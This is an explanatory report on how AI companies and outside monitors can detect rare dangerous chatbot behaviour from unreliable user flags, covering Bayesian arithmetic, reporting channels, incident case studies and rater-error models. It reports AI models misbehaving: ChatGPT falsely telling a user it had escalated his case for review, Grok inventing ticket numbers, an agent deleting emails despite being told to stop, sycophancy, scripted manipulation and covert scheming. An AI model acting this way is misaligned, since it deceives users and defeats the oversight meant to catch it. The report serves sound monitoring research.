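# Detecting rare dangerous AI behaviour from many unreliable human reports

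## How much does one flag tell us about a rare behaviour?

AI companies test chat assistants before release, but the tests cover only situations that somebody thought of. Once millions of people use an assistant, it soon encounters situations the tests missed, and occasionally it does something dangerous in them, such as deceiving its user, encouraging a delusion or helping with an attack. Often only the user sees this happen.

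Most AI assistants give users some way to object. A *flag* is any signal from a person that a model's behaviour may be wrong, from a thumbs-down to a written complaint. A flag with a description or transcript is a *report*, and the person or account that sends a flag is a *reporter*. Social media platforms and drug regulators have collected similar signals for much longer than AI companies, so a good part of the evidence about the quality of such signals comes from those two fields.

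A company that receives a flag may want to know whether the conversation was dangerous, because the user may need help, and whether the model has a dangerous tendency, because that would put everyone else who uses it at risk. The two answers can differ. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that one person's bad experience need not mean that anything is wrong with the system, but that many similar experiences may well mean that. OpenAI, for instance, withdrew an overly flattering version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 only after a wave of complaints. For the gravest behaviours, a single case might be alarming enough once somebody has confirmed it.

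### The arithmetic of a rare event

How much a flag tells us depends on a few quantities. *Prevalence* is the share of conversations that contain the dangerous behaviour. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a dangerous conversation draws a flag, and the *false-flag rate* is the probability that a harmless one does. The *likelihood ratio* is sensitivity divided by the false-flag rate. A reviewer with a long queue will mostly care about *precision*, the share of flags that are correct.

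Take a service with 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 contains the dangerous behaviour. That makes 100 dangerous conversations daily. Suppose users flag 2% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones. A typical day then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,002 | 9,989,998 | 10,000,000 |

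Users are twenty times as likely to flag a dangerous conversation as a harmless one, but only about one in 5,000 flagged conversations is dangerous. On roughly one day in eight, an expert who read every flagged conversation would find no dangerous ones, because users would have flagged none of that day's 100.

These numbers are invented, but they aren't wildly unrealistic. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that content in the company's "severe harms" class made up 0.0003% of views on the messaging app Snapchat in the second half of 2025. That is 3 in a million, while the example assumes 10 in a million. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant at Google through about 6,300 conversations. Users gave a rating, either thumbs-up or thumbs-down, in about 2% of them.

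Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result as the table and is easier to extend. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write D for a dangerous conversation, H for a harmless one and F for a flag:

P(D | F) / P(H | F) = [P(D) / P(H)] × [P(F | D) / P(F | H)]

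The left side is the odds of danger after a flag. On the right, the first bracket is the odds before the flag, which depend only on prevalence, and the second is the likelihood ratio. So a flag multiplies the odds of danger by the likelihood ratio, whatever the odds were before. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99,999, and one flag multiplies them by 20, which raises the probability of danger from 0.001% to about 0.02%.

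It's tempting to conclude that users should simply try harder, but that would help less than one might expect. If they flagged every dangerous conversation without exception, the day's catch would be 100 true flags among 10,100, a precision of about 1%. Cutting the false-flag rate a hundredfold, with sensitivity still at a dismal 2%, would leave 2 true flags among 102, a precision of about 2%. When the behaviour is this rare, the harmless conversations are so numerous that their small error rate swamps everything else. (Sensitivity still matters for a different purpose, since it decides how many of the 100 cases anyone ever hears about.)

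### One witness per conversation

Suppose several people judged the same conversation with *conditional independence*, meaning that once the truth about the conversation is fixed, one person's error gives no information about another's. Each further flag would then multiply the odds by 20 again.

| Witnesses who all flag the same case | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.02% |
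| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 97% |

Reports from four mediocre witnesses would be enough to make danger more likely than not. Real witnesses tend to share their mistakes, so the probability would rise more slowly, but combining reports still helps, and public platforms benefit from it. According to Social Media Today, TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, covering 30,128 separate items, or nearly two reports per item.

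Only the user witnesses a private chat, so the sequence in the table stops at its second row, at 0.02%. The company can ask other people to judge the transcript, but that costs money and intrudes on the user's privacy, and doing it for 10,000 flagged conversations a day would take a large staff. It does have many flags from different people about different conversations, so evidence from users has to come mostly from pooling across conversations. The company can learn much more from pooled flags about the model's tendency than about what happened in any one chat.

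Pooling all the flags into one count is too slow a way to detect a rare behaviour. If harmless conversations draw about 10,000 flags a day, chance alone will move that total up or down by about 100 (the square root of 10,000, assuming that users flag independently of one another). A new dangerous behaviour at the prevalence in the example adds two flags a day. Even if the background rate never changed, these extra flags would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to add up to twice the chance variation in the running total. Counting only reports of one specific behaviour excludes most of the false flags, and could reveal the same two cases a day within days or weeks.

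### What silence is worth

The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence of safety than a flag is of danger. Users stay silent in 98% of dangerous conversations and 99.9% of harmless ones, so silence multiplies the odds of danger by 0.98/0.999, or about 0.98. About 156 users would have to see the same conversation and stay silent to cancel out a single flag. A company therefore shows very little about rare dangerous behaviour by pointing to millions of conversations that nobody complained about.

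Medicine has measured this kind of under-reporting for decades. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries, compared the side effects that researchers found through intensive data collection with those that had reached the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. That range corresponds to a sensitivity between 2% and 18%, so the 2% in the running example is at the low end of a realistic range. Among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share unreported was still 85%.

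Reporting rates vary widely around these averages. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study in which the national system had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file. Sensitivity evidently depends on the place and its reporting habits as well as on the harm.

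In these medical cases somebody had recognised the harm, but users of AI models often don't. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. At ten fixed points across the two tasks, the chatbot was instructed to manipulate them by flattering them, favouring one hotel over another, claiming human memories, slipping in an unrequested topic, or giving harmful advice. Participants could flag any message, but four in five flagged none of the manipulative ones. In the control group, which had no help, the average participant flagged 3.7% of them. Participants briefed in advance on the five tactics flagged only about 10%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable in groups of 30.

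Two of the researchers used a codebook to look for manipulation, without knowing which messages were scripted to contain it. Each found it in 45 of the 51 sampled messages that were meant to contain it and in 2 of the 99 that were not. Assuming the messages followed the script, that is a sensitivity of 88% and a likelihood ratio of about 44. Much of the gap between that 88% and the users' 3.7% must come from the researchers paying closer attention and knowing what to look for, which someone planning a week in Paris mostly can't do.

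Deliberate concealment makes bad behaviour even harder to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to push the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants picked one, against 22.4% with ordinary search placement. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone directly whether the system had steered them, which is a much easier test than waiting for people to complain. Only 22.3% of those who had used the persuasive chatbot had noticed any bias, and the study's overall detection score, which also requires naming the right books, was 17.9%. When the chatbot was also told to hide the persuasion, the score fell to 9.5%. Participants who noticed bias could usually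 identify the books the chatbot had pushed, so the scores were low mainly because most people noticed nothing.

Pooling adds up many small pieces of evidence, so it only works if each piece carries some information. If a model deceives people so well that they flag deceptive conversations no more often than honest ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a million flags give no information about the deception.

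For harms that people enjoy, the ratio can drop below 1. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, so it could count harms whether or not users complained. It found severe potential for "reality distortion", such as the assistant confirming a user's delusion of persecution, in 0.076% of the conversations, which is 76 times the prevalence in the running example. The paper also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up than the rest, as did those where the transcript showed that the user had taken on a false belief. Ratings fell below average only where users had acted on the assistant's advice or judgment in ways they often came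 to regret. Among rated conversations, a thumbs-down was therefore evidence against a distorted belief. The flattery in the *AI Watchdog* experiment fits this pattern, since participants flagged it 4.0% of the time and went along with the suggestion that came with it 77.0% of the time.

Some people also notice a problem, dislike it and still don't report it. In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 social media users who had flagged content. Even these users complained of the mental effort of fitting a problem into the platform's categories, and worried about their privacy. A chat transcript may be much more personal than someone else's public post, so people are probably more reluctant to flag one.

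### How often reporters are right

No one has published the precision of flags for dangerous AI behaviour. In other settings, precision ranges from under 1% to nearly 100%, and the reasons it varies so much are more useful than any single number.

The most favourable-sounding study of ordinary users is *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015). It examined 10 million abuse reports from 2012 and 2013 on Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer site where human inspectors checked each report. The number of flags each user made correlated with the number inspectors upheld, at 0.80 for flags on questions and 0.92 for flags on answers. These correlations don't show what share of flags were upheld, because the correlation would have been 1 even if inspectors had upheld exactly one flag in ten from every user. So they don't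 support the paper's conclusion that a reported item very likely broke the rules. They do suggest that prolific reporters were not, as a group, much less accurate than occasional ones, and so that there was no large group filing bad reports in bulk. Users also failed to report many offenders, since about 40% of those whose accounts Yahoo suspended had never received a flag, although anyone could have sent one.

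Snap publishes counts that give a rough estimate of precision, the share of reports that are right. In the second half of 2025, Snapchat users filed 22,125,467 reports in the app, and the company took 6,858,386 enforcement actions in response, or 31 for every 100 reports. Several reports can concern one post, which lowers the ratio, and "right" here means that the company's own review agreed, typically within about a minute.

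The ratio of enforcements to reports varies enormously by subject. For sexual content it was about 51 enforcements per 100 reports, for harassment and bullying 14, and for terrorism and violent extremism fewer than 1. Snap estimates that sexual content that broke the rules made up about 51 in every million views, and terrorist content about 0.3. Putting these prevalences and the enforcement ratios into Bayes' rule gives a likelihood ratio of around 20,000 for both categories. By this estimate, a terrorism flag is about as informative as a flag for sexual content, but it leads to enforcement far less often because terrorist content is so much rarer on the app. The calculation is crude, because the terrorism figure has only one significant digit, some reports concern accounts and not posts, and reviewers may enforce under a different heading from the one the reporter chose. The likelihood ratio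 also isn't the same for every category, since hate speech comes out nearer 300,000. Still, the calculation shows that precision can be a very misleading measure of how good reporters are.

A likelihood ratio of 20,000 is a thousand times the one in the running example. At that ratio, a single flag in the example would raise the probability of danger to about 17%, but users would have to flag no more than one harmless conversation in a million, or ten a day. A form that asks about one specific, visible harm might come close to this. A general thumbs-down button almost certainly can't, because people also press it when the AI gives a dull answer or refuses a request.

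How much a flag tells us also depends on who sends it. Point de Contact, a French organisation with "trusted flagger" status under the European Union's Digital Services Act, sent platforms 29,640 notifications in 2025. Platforms removed the content in 97% of cases, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025*. An organisation like this can choose what to send and knows the rules it is applying. However, it sends far fewer reports than the millions from Snapchat's users, and its removal rate doesn't measure how much content it missed.

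Ordinary users, by contrast, often object to things the reviewer isn't looking for. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on online games, where players used the button for toxic behaviour to report teammates they blamed for losing. In AI chats, the equivalent seems to be complaints about personal taste. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend extracted the complaints and corrections that people type in real conversations, then had a language model judge which would apply to any user who asked the same question. It judged that 47.9% would. The rest were objections like that of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. Even the complaints that apply to everyone are nearly always about ordinary mistakes.

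The same paper gives a reason for caution about using another model to throw out worthless flags. The researchers planted errors in good answers and asked models to repair them, with and without a simulated user's complaint. A small model fixed 42.7% of the errors without the complaint and 77.9% with it; a larger one fixed 86.3% and 95.6%. The complaints therefore supplied something the models had missed. For the cases where the larger model had succeeded only with the complaint, the researchers asked a still stronger model to compare the two repairs. It preferred the correct one only 54.6% of the time. The task was to compare answers rather than sort flags, but a filter with the same blind spot would tend to discard complaints about the faults that only the user had caught.

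## What reports about AI models are collected now, and who acts on them?

Someone who thinks an AI model has behaved dangerously can report it through at least six channels. The channels differ in who uses them and what evidence they collect, and for most of them it is hard to find anyone who tallies the reports.

| Channel | Who can report | Evidence attached | Who adds the reports up |
|---|---|---|---|
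| Rating in the app | Any user | The rated answer, seldom a reason | The company, mostly as averages |
| Company form or support email | Any user | A description, sometimes a transcript | The company, if anyone |
| Expert flaw report | Mainly security researchers | Steps for reproducing the flaw | Usually nobody, since staff fix flaws one at a time |
| Public incident database | Anyone, though most entries start from news | News stories, rarely internal logs | Editors or software, by type of harm |
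| Official route | Companies; in California, the public too | A short statement of what happened | A public authority |
| Social media post | Anyone | A screenshot or a link to the chat | A few outside researchers |

Forms for reporting AI faults ask for more than a frustrated user is likely to give, and often for the wrong things. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The systems had between 4 and about 20 compulsory fields, and only three accepted anonymous reports. Developers said that to fix a fault they need to know the model's version, the app or interface the person used, and where the person was. Most forms ask for the model's name but not for these details. Many of the AI researchers consulted didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and ordinary users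 presumably know even less.

Public databases have a wider scope but less detailed evidence. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and added 109 entries between February and April 2026, some of them about older events (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically extracts incidents from the news. Both probably miss most of what happens in private chats, which rarely make the news. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that voluntary databases also usually lack the sensitive records an investigator would need to find a cause, such as the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting).

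Outside experts face the same shortage. The evaluation group METR compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents* largely from public documents. Its cases include 21 from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies didn't notice or disclose.

### The April 2025 sycophancy episode

OpenAI published two accounts of the flattering GPT-4o update, and from them one can follow what became of each kind of signal.

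OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback.

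Before release, OpenAI's model did well on automated tests of its behaviour, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem, and no release test measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

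The trial on users was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up and then treated users' approval as evidence of a good model, so a model that flattered people would tend to pass. The testers were experienced model designers who knew how the model was supposed to behave, so one flag from them was probably much stronger evidence than one user's rating, even though they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

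The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and it finished about 24 hours later, roughly five days after the rollout began.

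Dai and colleagues, whose paper opens with this case, argue that OpenAI noticed the problem because enough people posted about it. OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up, but it lists user feedback as only one of the signals it was watching, so it is uncertain how much the posts influenced its decision. Some of the posts came from people who had deliberately provoked the model into saying something awful. Those examples showed that the model could say such things, but not how often it did so unprovoked.

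These complaints were unusually easy to notice and act on. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, the fault was widespread, and the complaints were very similar. OpenAI had made one obvious recent change and had an older version ready to restore.

### Complaints with no single cause

Anthropic had a much harder time that summer, when three server bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one bug from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September, and the two affected overlapping sets of models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the resulting complaints were a confusing mixture that pointed to no single cause.

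According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't at first connect the jump with a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers. The change had made one of the three bugs far more common, and at the worst hour that bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, highlighted another obstacle from the postmortem: privacy rules limit engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. A report with a transcript therefore alerts the company to a possible problem and gives engineers something they can examine.

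Poor answers aren't dangerous in this report's sense, but a company would have the same trouble diagnosing a dangerous behaviour, and its rarity would make it far harder to find. Anthropic had trouble finding this bug even though, at its peak, it was 16,000 times as common as the behaviour in the running example.

Much the same thing happened in spring 2026 with the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic made three unrelated changes between 4 March and 16 April, each affecting different users on a different schedule. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company says it began investigating in early March, but at first the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and its internal tests didn't reproduce the faults. It reversed the last of the changes on 20 April, and Fortune (2026) described its response to users as slow. Anthropic credits the eventual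 fixes to people who used the tool's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce, and a few such reports apparently helped more than many general complaints.

### A complaint that reached nobody

A user can also notice a danger and describe it accurately, but still fail to tell the company. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that he had discovered critical internet vulnerabilities and that the fate of the world was in his hands.

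Once Brooks realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he doubted this, it said it had raised a flag manually, and a few hours later it said the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. These claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review and can't see whether any automatic system has flagged a conversation.

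Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described the psychological harm and offered the transcripts. After some automated messages, he got a reply with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the information it stored about him. When he objected, he received general advice about chatbot errors and a suggestion to use the thumbs-down button. A third, more detailed attempt was also unsuccessful.

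By the definitions used so far, Brooks had done everything a reporter could do. His case shows that a measure of sensitivity must count only the flags that reach somebody who can act on them. If users flag 2% of dangerous conversations but only half of those flags reach a person who understands them, the company's effective sensitivity is 1%. False confirmations are especially damaging because a user who believes the report went through has no reason to send it again.

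OpenAI may not have needed a complaint to find this conversation, since Adler found that the company's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages in it. But people still have to read what such tools flag, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that can't keep up with the disturbing material in users' chats.

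### Tying reports to decisions

Dai and colleagues propose a remedy called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular system report specific experiences with it. An administrator pools these reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and certain findings lead to specific actions. One precedent is VAERS, the American register of possible vaccine side effects, where officials investigate when a reaction is reported more often than expected.

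The administrator can be the company that runs the system (a first party), an organisation that uses it (a second party) or an outsider such as a regulator or campaign group (a third party). Dai and colleagues imagine a hospital that collects staff and patient reports about an AI tool for writing up appointments. If the reports showed repeated errors in the notes from visits about pregnancy complications, the hospital could warn its maternity staff and tell the developer.

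When the behaviour is very rare, it matters a lot who administers the reports. Suppose the hospital's staff had 1,000 conversations a day with the model in the running example. They would meet the dangerous behaviour about once every 100 days, and at a sensitivity of 2% the hospital would receive a true flag about once in 14 years. The company sees all 10 million conversations, knows how many there were and can withdraw the model, but it also has the most to lose from an alarm. A regulator doesn't have that conflict of interest and could compare several companies' models, but it would need the companies to hand over transcripts and usage figures.

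The proposal is narrower than most existing methods. Incident databases collect separate events involving any AI system, usually from the news, and don't pool individual experiences of one system. Programmes that pay experts to find flaws usually handle each one separately. Anthropic's tool Clio groups conversations by topic, but it starts from all chats, whether or not anybody complained. Dai and colleagues regard their idea as an addition to these methods, not a replacement. They also warn against relying on social media as a substitute, because it favours problems likely to go viral.

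They don't specify how to pool the reports, and in June 2025 they knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI. A later version, for a 2026 machine-learning conference, is still titled *Mechanisms for Aggregated Individual Reporting Should be Established for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. In the original paper's ChatGPT example, OpenAI would restore an older model after reports of "wide-scale" safety-critical behaviour. This wouldn't fit a rare danger very well. The behaviour in the running example would affect 100 conversations a day, but it isn't wide-scale in any ordinary sense.

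FLARE-AI, the reporting system that came out of the survey of 12 forms, deals with the earlier step of getting a usable report to the right people. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that reporters wanted a short form while recipients wanted a detailed one. As a compromise, the form has six compulsory fields, and further questions appear only when earlier answers make them relevant. It produces a standard, machine-readable report that the reporter can download or send to several developers, security bodies and databases at once. Sending it to several recipients is particularly useful when a flaw affects more than one company's models, because recipients don't normally pass reports to one another.

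A reporter who attaches child sexual abuse material as evidence may be committing a crime. The survey also found that only one of the 12 existing forms gave any guidance about this. Longpre and colleagues included such guidance in FLARE-AI.

A better form makes each report more informative, and standard fields should make reports easier to pool. But a better form won't help when users never notice the danger, and it will probably appeal most to people who already know they have found a flaw.

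### What the law requires

Official reporting duties fall mostly on companies and apply to serious incidents. Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of systems classed as high-risk must report events such as a death, serious harm to health or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines as 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. A separate article of the Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

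California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes some events that have not hurt anyone. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

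SB 53 also lets members of the public submit reports, which must give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. From 2027, it must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with identifying details removed.

Few ordinary users will have seen anything that qualifies. The clause on deception covers a model that deceives its developer, so it would not apply to Brooks, whom ChatGPT misled for weeks. The European definition might cover serious harm to a user's health, but not a near miss. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which high-risk industries collect routinely. They also list unsettled questions about how to count incidents, such as whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, and how to count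 harm that one model does to many people. A regulator could receive very different totals for the same rare behaviour depending on the answers.

A company also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. So even a reporting duty that applies only to companies depends partly on someone reading users' reports.

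### Searching public posts

Outside monitors without access to private chats can still study what people publish. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did this in *Scheming in the wild*, for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the model's users or developers don't share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions.

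The researchers searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with scheming or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded the obviously irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in the rest from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event.

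| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first filter | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

About one collected post in 3,800 reached the third stage. In one incident, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Another user found that xAI's chatbot Grok had for months invented review queues, ticket numbers and channels to human staff, much as ChatGPT had done with Brooks. Most of the harm was limited or reversible, and the researchers found no catastrophic case. Some of the worst damage might have come from incompetence, since a model with no hidden goal can delete a database by misunderstanding an instruction.

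The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter increased only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so more discussion of scheming can't easily explain the whole rise. But companies were releasing more capable AI agents during those months, and people were probably using them more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models became more likely to misbehave or had more opportunities, because they don't know how many conversations took place. They add that people may also have become better at documenting what they saw.

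The centre has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that July's total was almost double June's, and IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gave the figures as 306 and 158. But the original paper had already found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, so either July was not a record or the counting method changed in between. In both cases, one month's jump is weak evidence of a trend. The OECD's monitor combined coverage of July's more than 300 incidents into a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

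The method is quick, needs no company's permission, and found many incidents that the AI Incident Database lacked. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that open sources could let charities and independent researchers watch for loss of control too, but that relying on them alone has limits. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, so coding agents dominate the collection, and consumer chats are probably under-represented. Users can also only post what they notice. The researchers found no clear case of a model giving false reasons for its actions, and they suspect this is because such cases are hard to spot outside an experiment.

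Reports can also be faked, since anyone can edit a screenshot, although nobody can alter a chat that the company hosts at a public link. The scoring model had instructions to give lower scores to jokes, scams and implausible stories, which should catch careless fakes more often than skilful ones.

The scores are harder to trust than they first appear. Two experts checked them by scoring 52 posts by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their combined verdict. That is respectable for such a difficult judgment, but the researchers had chosen the 52 posts to include plenty of examples of the behaviours they were looking for, which are very rare in the real stream. If the model wrongly gave a passing score to 1 in 500 of the 183,420 posts it read, it would produce about 370 false reports, or roughly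 40% of the 895. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low. About three quarters of the final incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest passing mark, so a slightly stricter scorer could have removed most of them.

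## How can raters' error rates be estimated when the truth is unknown?

The two experts who checked the scoring model in *Scheming in the wild* sometimes disagreed, so at least one of them was sometimes wrong. A company reviewing flagged chats has the same problem, because it can show each transcript to several raters, either human reviewers or *judge models* (language models instructed to assess another model's output), but has no correct answers to check their ratings against.

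Treating the most senior reviewer's judgments as the truth biases the error rates estimated for everyone else, as Walter and Irwig warn in their review of the same practice in medicine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chats are dangerous, and the senior reviewer catches 80 of them but also flags 45 harmless chats. A colleague catches 70% of dangerous chats and flags 10% of harmless ones. If the two make their mistakes independently, the colleague will flag about 60 of the 125 chats the senior reviewer flagged, so the colleague's sensitivity will appear to be 48% instead of 70%.

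A *latent-class model* estimates each rater's error rates without an answer key. It treats the true labels as unobserved and infers them, along with the error rates, from the pattern of agreement among the raters.

### What agreement reveals

The idea is easiest to follow in a simplified version, the *one-coin model*, where each rater is right with a fixed probability whether the chat is dangerous or harmless. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. Write p₁ for the probability that rater 1 is right, and define that rater's skill as a₁ = 2p₁ − 1. Skill is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. If the raters' errors are conditionally independent, a little algebra gives:

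2 × (agreement rate of raters 1 and 2) − 1 = a₁ × a₂

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of chats, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products of skills are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels out raters 2 and 3:

a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So rater 1 has a skill of 0.8, which means being right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3. None of these estimates requires knowing the true labels. Rater 1 has the highest estimated accuracy because the other two each agree with rater 1 more often than they agree with each other.

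With only two raters, knowing how often they agree isn't enough to calculate their error rates. An agreement rate of 74% could come from one rater who is right 90% of the time and another who is right 80% of the time, from two who are each right about 85% of the time, or from one who is always right and another who is right 74% of the time.

### The Dawid-Skene model

A single accuracy figure is too crude a measure of a rater when dangers are rare. If 10% of chats are dangerous, a rater who calls every chat harmless is right 90% of the time but misses every dangerous one.

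*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the model that most later work builds on. It was motivated by patient records, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and record different answers. The model gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table with the probability of each answer for each possible true label. When the only labels are "dangerous" and "harmless", this table has two free numbers, the rater's sensitivity and false-flag rate. (Medical papers usually quote *specificity*, which is one minus the false-flag rate.) The model also includes a parameter for prevalence and assumes conditional independence.

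In the running example, only about 1 flagged conversation in 5,000 is dangerous. Suppose a first filter keeps both of a day's true flags and discards enough of the others that 10% of what remains is dangerous. That leaves 20 chats a day, so the company would need about seven weeks to collect 1,000. Three reviewers label all of them:

| Reviewer | Sensitivity | False-flag rate | Effect of a "dangerous" vote on the odds | Effect of a "harmless" vote on the odds |
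|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | × 16 | × 0.21 |
| B | 70% | 10% | × 7 | × 0.33 |
| C | 60% | 10% | × 6 | × 0.44 |

Say A and B vote "dangerous" and C votes "harmless". The probability that a chat is dangerous and gets these votes is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.0224. The probability that it is harmless and gets them is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.00405. Given these votes, the probability that the chat is dangerous is therefore 0.0224 / (0.0224 + 0.00405), or about 85%. If only C votes "dangerous", the two products are 0.0036 and 0.07695, and the probability is about 4.5%.

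Here are all eight possible patterns, with D for "dangerous" and H for "harmless":

| Votes of A, B, C | Chats per 1,000 | Majority verdict | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| D D D | 34 | Dangerous | 99% |
| D D H | 26 | Dangerous | 85% |
| D H D | 18 | Dangerous | 78% |
| H D D | 17 | Dangerous | 50% |
| D H H | 46 | Harmless | 21% |
| H D H | 83 | Harmless | 7% |
| H H D | 81 | Harmless | 4.5% |
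| H H H | 695 | Harmless | 0.3% |

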